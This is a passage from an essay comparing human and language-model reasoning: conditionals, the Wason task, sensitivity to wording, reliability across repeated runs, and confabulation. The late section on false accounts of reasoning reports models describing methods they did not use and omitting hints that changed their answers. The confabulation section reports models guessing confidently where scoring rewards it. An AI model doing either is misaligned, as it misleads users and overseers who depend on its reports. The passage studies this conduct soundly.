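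Calling these answers errors is questionable. Morosi and colleagues scored the human reading as correct, so a model loses the point for answering that nobody can tell whether Paul got the money, although logic supports that answer. By the same standard, people were wrong about the pizza 43% of the time. The researchers also excluded 51 people, some for failing simple check questions and others for reasons such as a language disorder. These exclusions probably made the human answers more uniform.

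Still, people changed their reading to suit the sentence, while most models applied one reading throughout. In everyday use, this could lead an assistant to doubt whether there was any pizza, which would be annoying. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest of them may have answered the question as a logic puzzle because it resembles one.

### People on the same kinds of problem

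People often reason poorly about conditionals when the content is abstract. In the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, four cards each have a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides show, for example, 7, 8, D and d. The rule is that if a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other. Participants choose the cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The correct choices are 7, which might have a lowercase letter on the back, and d, which might have an odd number. Most people choose 7 and D, but nothing on the back of D could break the rule.

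*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies in which fewer than 10% of people got this right. People do better when the rule is a duty, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Abe and colleagues wrote 80 problems about duties and 80 abstract ones, and gave them to nine downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, solved all the problems about duties and 70% of the abstract ones. The weakest, Gemma 3 4B, solved 17.5% of the problems about duties and 12.5% of the abstract ones.

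The better models do far better than people on this famous puzzle, but the comparison is loose because Abe and colleagues tested no people themselves and the models have probably read many explanations of the puzzle. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. People tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions, even if the rule contains a "not". One smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, did the same. When the rule stated a duty without a "not", it made the right decision about the second card 55% of the time. This rose to 95% when the second half of the rule contained a "not", so that the card mentioned in the rule was also the right one.

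Another shared weakness is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds valid, but the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. Psychologists have known for decades that people find it hard to separate an argument's form from its content. Song and colleagues report a similar effect in models and suggest that models inherit such biases partly from text that people wrote.

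Few studies give people and models the same items under similar conditions. In another of Wason's puzzles, people try to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. They choose when to announce a guess and stop once they are right. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gives models this puzzle, but the models must alternate between tests and guesses for a fixed number of turns and never learn whether a guess was correct.

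Studdiford and Lupyan come closer to a fair comparison. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with two options for a missing word. People chose the expected word 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. Most people know that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but they often gave the same answer when the soup was on the table. They also tended to say that a wagon moves when Ali pushes on it while sitting inside. Inattention doesn't explain this, because people in a second group often made the same mistake when they saw an item again, and even defended it.

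Some of these mistakes may come from good conversational habits. People assume that a speaker who mentions a stove has a reason to, so they connect it with the soup. Morosi and colleagues count inferences of this kind as successes, while Studdiford and Lupyan count them as errors. People may therefore lead in one study, and the best models in the other, partly because people infer more from a sentence than strictly follows from it.

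Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns. They have direct evidence for models, because disturbing the parts of a network that respond to specific content changed how closely its answers resembled people's. They could not do the same to human brains. Their result still weakens the common argument that models only match patterns. That argument relies on the fact that models' success depends on irrelevant content, but people's success depends on it too.

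### The argument from easy failures

People often conclude that models are not intelligent because they fail at problems a child can solve. This follows only if anything intelligent can solve every problem a child can. Henry Molaison is a counterexample, because he was intelligent but could not remember a conversation from the day before, as any child can. Using children as the standard of difficulty is also arbitrary, since using a calculator instead would make everyone who can't multiply ten-digit numbers unintelligent.

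A better version of the argument is that failure at an easy task is evidence that a model's harder successes are not what they seem. If a student hands in perfect calculus but can't add fractions, the teacher reasonably suspects copying, because people learn fractions first and need them for calculus. Models don't learn in that order, so the inference is much weaker when applied to them. But this reply also weakens the case that models are intelligent. If a model's skills at fractions and calculus are only loosely related, its success at calculus is little evidence that it can add fractions, and nobody can infer broad ability from a few famous proofs.

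A single kind of problem that models reliably get wrong and people reliably get right is enough to refute the claim that models are better at everything, but it hardly weakens the claim that they are better than most people at most tasks. People who fail the Wason selection task are still considered generally intelligent, so by the same standard, a model's isolated mistakes don't rule out general intelligence.

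A failure is stronger evidence against a model's intelligence if it recurs on new versions of the problem, if people do well under the same conditions, and if ordinary aids such as paper or a code interpreter don't fix it. The collapse in models' accuracy on long calculations recurs on new problems, but code fixes it, and nobody has shown that people would do better by hand. At least for promises, the literal reading of conditionals by 2025 models also recurs on new versions of the problem, and people do well under the same conditions, but it is debatable whether this is a failure of reasoning.

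A lower error rate also doesn't make a model's mistakes easier to predict. In Studdiford and Lupyan's scenes, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer mistakes than people, but their results matched the human pattern less closely than those of some weaker models. Someone checking a strong model's work therefore can't rely on their own sense of which questions are hard, because the model may get one wrong that seems easy to them.

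## Sensitivity to wording and inconsistent answers

A model's mistakes are also hard to predict because the same model can answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell asks why models answer a question perfectly in one wording but do poorly with another that means the same thing to a person. She takes this as evidence that what models have learned about the world differs from human understanding. Some critics go further and conclude that no stable ability produces the answers.

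### Four kinds of inconsistency

A model may give different answers when someone repeats exactly the same prompt. It may change its answer when the prompt says the same thing in other words, or when only the formatting changes, such as the spacing or the layout of the answer options. It may also answer separate questions in ways that can't all be right, for example by saying that Anna is older than Ben and, in another session, that Ben is older than Anna. (Answers that shift to please the user are a separate problem.)

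For repeated prompts, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and calculate

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, counts only the tasks on which a model succeeds *k* times out of *k*.

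For paraphrases, the simplest measure is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals. This ratio can hide changes in individual answers, because a question that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, therefore also count the questions on which correctness changes. They distinguish a model's latent capability, the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording, from its reliable capability, the share it gets right in every wording.

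*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes many versions of each question, with typos, extra spaces and other changes that leave the task the same. It then calculates what share of the variation in a model's results occurs between versions of the same question. This share is zero if the model gets the same half of the questions right in every version, and 100% if it gets each question right in exactly half the versions.

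Researchers can count how many pairs of a model's answers to logically linked questions contradict each other. They can also check whether a model that solves one problem solves another that needs the same steps.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency over repeated runs and robustness to rewording as separate properties, since an agent may have one without the other. For example, in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores from Rabanser's study, the agent with the lowest consistency over repeated runs lost the least accuracy when the instructions changed.

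### Why the answers vary

Answers vary partly because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model assigns. If a token that starts a wrong step has a probability of 10%, about one run in ten will go wrong there, and the rest of the answer builds on the mistake.

A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer the same every time, but in practice it can still vary. Computers round numbers when they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software picks.

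Some wordings produce worse answers on average, which chance doesn't explain. The likely cause is that training also teaches a model to associate particular words with particular steps. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, noticed that models often treated the word "discount" as a signal to multiply, whatever the context. Multiplying is usually right in school math problems that mention a discount, so a model with this habit can do well until a problem includes a discount that doesn't affect the answer.

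### The kiwi problem

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known test of this weakness. Its results are dated, since the newest models it tested, o1-preview and o1-mini, are from September 2024. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took 100 grade-school word problems from a public benchmark and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in the blanks 50 ways for each problem, which gave 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

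Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models' scores. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original problems and 94.9% on the changed ones, while o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%. Scores fell more for smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, which dropped from 87% to 79.1%.

The researchers then added a clause that seems relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

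| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only 8. The new problems also contained larger numbers on average, and adjusting for this removed the effect in about half of those 8. With only 100 original problems, a real drop could easily miss significance, so the other 12 models may still have been affected.

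Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with irrelevant clauses, where the drops were far too large to be chance. Nobody gave these problems to people, though, and some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too, assuming a teacher wouldn't mention them for no reason. That assumption doesn't explain every mistake. One problem gives today's prices for some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

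Newer models seem better at ignoring irrelevant material, at least in logic puzzles. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to each puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost relatively little accuracy, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from 2025, fell 26 points from 77%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), several small downloadable models made no mistakes on four-step deductions even with 128 irrelevant rules, although a small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 of them. Word problems may still be harder. In *DAGGER* (2026), small reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when such problems contained distracting details. An extra rule is probably easier to ignore than a detail that looks like it should be subtracted. A correct answer to the kiwi problem would now prove little, because the problem and its solution have been on the web since 2024.

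### The arithmetic of repeated success

If a system is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Even a system this accurate would therefore make at least one error in about a third of such series.

A model's errors are often not independent, because some questions are harder for it than others. The table shows three systems that each answer correctly 95% of the time on average. The last column shows how often the majority of five answers to the same question would be correct, assuming that a system's wrong answers to that question are always the same.

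| Chance of a right answer | Right eight times running | Right by majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every question | 66% | 99.9% |
| 100% on half the questions, 90% on the others | 72% | 99.6% |
| 100% on 95% of the questions, 0% on the others | 95% | 95% |

The 66% is thus the worst case for repeated attempts at the same question. Errors can also cluster within a long task, since an early mistake tends to cause later ones. For a given average error rate, clustering means that more runs have no errors, but the runs that do have errors contain more of them.

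The system that contradicts itself most is the easiest to improve, because taking a majority vote over its answers removes nearly all of its errors, whereas voting doesn't help the perfectly consistent system, which always gets the same 5% of questions wrong.

### How consistent recent models are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models acted as agents on 165 research tasks that required web browsing and other tools, and on 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and gave the agents five paraphrases of each task. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. On the research tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

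Princeton's published scores look somewhat better than that summary. Consistency over repeated runs ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the four most accurate agents have the four highest scores. The most accurate agent scored 0.85, meaning that two runs of the same task both succeeded or both failed about 91% of the time. For the least consistent agent, the figure is about 72%. Part of the strong agents' lead follows from their accuracy, since the outcomes of an agent that nearly always succeeds can't vary much. An early version of the study made every agent look worse because a faulty formula gave a score of zero to any task without five identical outcomes.

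The most accurate agent lost about a tenth of its accuracy when the instructions were reworded, and the most sensitive one lost about a quarter. These are large drops for a change that shouldn't matter, although a paraphrase that accidentally left out a detail would have the same effect.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports on the company's own test of office tasks. GPT-5.5, the best of 18 models, succeeded in all five attempts on 52% of the tasks. A model with an 88% chance of success on every attempt would get this result, but so would one that always succeeded on about half the tasks and always failed on the rest.

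Results for single questions vary more from study to study. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5 by 5.7. Typos and changes in spacing lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. These figures are for the most harmful change of each type, and the researchers set GPT-5 to reason as little as possible, so accuracy should fall less in normal use.

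*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found almost no effect from the style of the prompt. On 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with no special instructions, 98.6% in the role of an expert, and 98.6% in a fixed format. Few individual answers could have changed between the first two conditions, since at most 2.6% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

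When a model is right less often, more of its answers can change without affecting its overall accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. GPT-5 got about 80% right overall, with nearly the same accuracy in both languages. Individual answers changed with the language, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

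Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 models from April 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and six versions of Qwen 3. Rewording usually changed overall accuracy by less than 5 points, but for some models it changed whether the answer was correct on up to 23% of the questions. Flawed paraphrases may explain some of this, as in the contamination audit's rewording experiment. On school math problems, average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for every model, strong or weak, as it would if a few paraphrases were flawed. Human readers found that 2% to 8% of the paraphrases, depending on the benchmark, did not mean exactly the same thing as the original questions.

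Some models are also consistent on open questions. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked both models 15 questions about bird flu in five versions, 30 times each. The meaning of their answers stayed largely the same, but this consistency doesn't show that they were correct.

### Inconsistency in people

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that small changes affect AI models on many tasks where people are robust. This is plausible for typos and extra spaces, which rarely stop anyone from understanding a question, but it isn't true of wording in general.

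In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. With one program, 400 people would die for certain. With the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

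A 50-point swing is far larger than the effect of rewording on any of the recent models above. But Tversky and Kahneman chose their wording to change people's answers, while the studies of models mostly used ordinary paraphrases. The disease problem also has no correct answer, so people may be easier to sway on it than on a math problem.

The order of questions matters too. In an American survey from 1948, about 37% of people said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. When the interviewer first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, the figure rose to 73%. The first question probably reminded people that the same rule should apply to both sides, so this change is easier to justify than one caused by an extra space.

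Human experts are sometimes inconsistent too. In a 2012 study, 72 fingerprint examiners re-examined pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. They repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints matched or didn't match, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". The statistician Robert Hodgson had judges at a California wine competition unknowingly taste some wines three times from the same bottle. Only about one in ten consistently gave the same wine the same level of medal.

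The long gap in the fingerprint study makes it a fairer comparison with models. Someone who hears the same question twice in five minutes will remember the first answer and repeat it, whereas a model normally starts each session with no memory of the last one. The examiners' 90% is close to the 91% for Princeton's most accurate agent, but the comparison is rough because the tasks have almost nothing in common.

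### Ability and reliability

Inconsistent answers would show a lack of ability only if anyone who had an ability always used it when a question called for it. Few human abilities are that reliable. A basketball player who steadily makes 90% of her free throws clearly has an ability, even though nobody can predict which shots she will miss.

There is also direct evidence of an orderly process behind some unreliable answers. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined the inside of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, as it solved school math problems. They found that the network works in four stages, in which it discards the story's details, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates the result. Early in the process, a simple classifier could often identify the names in the problem. By layer 22 of 80,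 it did no better than chance, so the later stages apparently did not depend on whether the story was about ducks or kiwis.

Irrelevant clauses disrupted only the planning stage. When Qu and Gomes strengthened a small group of the network's components that counteracted the wrong plan, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed. The model seems to have an ability with a specific weakness, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only matched surface patterns.

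The objection is stronger if a model succeeds only with one particular wording, because that suggests it has memorized the answer. Success in at least one wording is therefore too weak a test of ability. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question asked in six wordings will be right at least once 82% of the time. Requiring success in every wording is too strict, since a single flawed paraphrase or slip means failure. The average score over many wordings, compared with the score expected from guessing, is a better measure.

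When people call someone intelligent, they usually mean ability more than reliability. A mathematician who proves a great theorem is brilliant even if she often miscalculates restaurant bills. Consistency alone doesn't make a system intelligent. The least accurate agent in the Princeton table succeeded on 17% of its tasks but had a consistency score of 0.80, mostly because it kept failing the same ones.

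Reliability still matters for some versions of the claim that models are more intelligent than humans. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the expected reward, so an agent that succeeds half the time gets half the credit. The formula gives the same score whether the failures are random or always occur on the same tasks. The claim that models are better than most people at most tasks also depends on how often they succeed, so a fair test would average results over several runs and wordings, for people as well as models. Reliability matters less when the claim rests on a single achievement, such as proving a famous conjecture, because one success is enough.

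Employers need reliability more than peak ability, so it matters a lot to them that a model's time horizon drops as the required success rate rises. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Asking several times and taking the majority answer can reduce random errors, though it costs more. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, and the repeated answer then looks more trustworthy than it is.

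## Confabulation

Repeating a question can also reveal that a model is making up its answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, in three attempts.

A confabulation is a false statement that a model produces fluently and presents as fact. Most papers call it a hallucination, although Kalai and colleagues note that it differs fundamentally from what people experience. Someone who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, which is not what happens when a model makes a false statement. "Confabulation" is a closer match. Neurologists use it for the plausible false stories that some patients with memory loss tell to fill a gap, without intending to deceive anyone. The word is still imperfect because these patients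 believe their stories, and researchers disagree about whether models believe anything.

If a model answered "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday, that would be ignorance rather than confabulation. A model that copies a wrong date from a newspaper, or drops a digit in a long sum, makes an error without inventing anything. A liar says something they think is false in order to mislead, and DeepSeek-V3 had no apparent reason to mislead anyone about a birthday. Models also make false statements that serve to please or persuade, which is a separate problem. These distinctions are hard to apply because a wrong date looks the same whatever produced it, so most published rates of "hallucination" include some ordinary errors.

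### Why text prediction leads to confabulation

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, one that has only been pre-trained, would produce false statements even if everything in its training text were true.

Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. It uses a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the network trained on, and the other half are false ones picked at random. The network gives every statement a probability, which can be used to classify it. If there are *E* possible false statements, a statement counts as valid when its probability is above 1 ÷ *E*.

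Suppose this rule wrongly accepts a share *f* of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1 ÷ *E*, so the network produces one of them at least a share *f* of the time. Suppose the rule also wrongly rejects a share *m* of the valid text. If the network imitates its training text well, about the same share *m* of its own output falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because valid statements are few and those below the threshold have tiny probabilities. In total, at least about *f* + *m* of the output is false. The rule's error rate on the test is the average of *f* and *m*, so the network produces falsehoods about twice as often as it misjudges them:

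rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V* ÷ *E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the shares of the network's output and of real text that are above the threshold. In a hypothetical case where the error rate in judging is 20%, *V* ÷ *E* is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, at least 37% of the network's statements would be false.

δ is a weak measure of calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training pushes δ toward zero, because whenever the two shares differ, the network could lower its −ln *p* penalty by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. The training that calibrates a base network therefore also makes it produce falsehoods wherever it can't tell true statements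 from false ones.

Spelling follows patterns, so a large network rarely gets it wrong, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday. The proof shows that for such facts, the rate of confabulation should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used it to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in a large body of text come up only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in more text of the same kind will belong to people who haven't come up at all. A well-calibrated network gives birthdays for such people as often as real text does, but it can only guess the dates. By contrast, Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom get it wrong.

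The full theorem subtracts a correction for chance, which can be large. If the single-occurrence share is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees a false-statement rate of at least about 8% after a million training examples, and at least about 18% after 100 million.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so the proof doesn't explain why finished products still confabulate. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points.

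Answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance *p* of being right is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Penalty for an error | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

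Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

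In the journal version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in each question. They tried this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a company chasing a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated the rule, the models scored higher with the precaution at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

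The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

This is good evidence that the models were overconfident, but it only indirectly supports the claim that scoring is to blame. The experiment shows which methods a different scoring rule would favor, but not that training under such a rule produces a model that confabulates less. Companies can also penalize errors in their own training whatever the public leaderboards reward, and OpenAI's newer model already made far fewer errors, though its accuracy was two points lower.

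### Whether confabulation is unavoidable

The theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies to well-calibrated base models, although the title suggests that confabulation can never be eliminated, and several writers have drawn that conclusion. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never confabulate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else. A model can also say it doesn't know when asked a question that nobody can answer.

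*Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework behind the 2023 theorem defines hallucination without reference to truth, and counts as a fact only what belongs to the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it can produce any statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By that standard, the correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude would be a hallucination, so the theorem is partly about saying anything new. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors.

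Any system that answers a wide range of questions from limited evidence will, like any person, sometimes state a falsehood with confidence. Even a well-calibrated speaker who asserts only what she is 99% sure of will be wrong once in a hundred assertions. Developers can control how often a model confidently states falsehoods by setting how sure it must be before it answers, but a stricter setting makes it withhold some correct answers.

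### How often current models do it

The best recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so models lose no points for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, and the top score was 44 by the time Artificial Analysis had tested GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the company has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

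Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Rounding could shift the last column by several points, and Fable 5.2 was given the newer version of the test. Even so, most of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. When Fable 5.2 lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

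This isn't true of every strong model. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. But a low rate doesn't require much ability. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the leaderboard, at 1%. OpenAI explains why with the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so, but one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough.

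*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Software recombines pieces of real names to make 62,411 false ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". It discards any that appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another model then judges whether each response declines to answer. Responses that don't decline count as hallucinations.

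Most of the 23 models tested are small or old. The newest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, failed on 6.3% of a sample of invented terms when asked whether the term existed, and on 41.6% when asked what it meant. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, failed on 87.3% of the questions about meaning. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, it gave the location as North Tarrytown, New York.

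The figures for questions about meaning probably overstate the problem. Anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug could reasonably explain the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug, and the benchmark would count this as a failure. Questions about dates are a better test, since nobody can work out when a nonexistent thing began. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on about 14% of those.

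Models can also make false claims when they decline to answer. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses and found false claims about related things in 17% of them. They also noticed that web search often helps, because a search for an invented name finds nothing. They did not test people.

Ordinary AI products can search the web, so testing them on voting questions is closer to normal use. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* how seven AI products answered common questions about 63 close races in the American midterm elections. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study, and the questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss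 a deadline or skip a required step. The error rate on these questions was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it has improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic had earlier reported that two older Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of its own test questions about the midterms, but a search helps only if it finds a current page and the model reads it correctly.

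Other election studies give higher figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. These studies measure confabulation only loosely. An incomplete answer may contain nothing false, and an outdated deadline may come from an old web page.

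### False accounts of their own reasoning

Models also confabulate about themselves. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum's rough size, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

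This is probably because the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Pre-training rewarded any internal method that gave the right digits, while the explanations in the training text came from people who had learned to carry the 1. The model's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the method the network used.

A reasoning model's written steps don't always include what led to its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Omitting a cause is a milder fault than inventing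 one, but it still misleads readers about why the model chose its answer.

### Confabulation in people

Psychologists found much the same thing in people decades earlier. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Some may have been partly right, since a shopper who compares the pairs from left to right and slightly favors the latest one could honestly say that it seemed better made.

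Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated choice blindness in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% if later suspicions are counted. One participant said he had chosen the woman in the swapped photograph because he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

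People also remember events that never happened. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults four short stories about their childhood, supposedly all from relatives. One of them, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. Seven people said they remembered it fully or in part, and six still did in later interviews. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott produced false memories in minutes by reading out lists such as "bed, rest, awake", which left out a related word, "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second.

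Brain damage can make the effect much stronger. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He pointed to a picture of a chicken with one hand and to a shovel with the other. The left half had no information about the snow, but the patient explained at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

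Confabulation in patients with memory loss may come from an exaggerated form of a normal process. Michael Kopelman reported in 1987 that when healthy people tried to recall a story after a long delay, they made mistakes resembling those that amnesic patients made after a short one. People seem more likely to invent details when their memories are weak, much as models are when a fact appeared only once in their training data.

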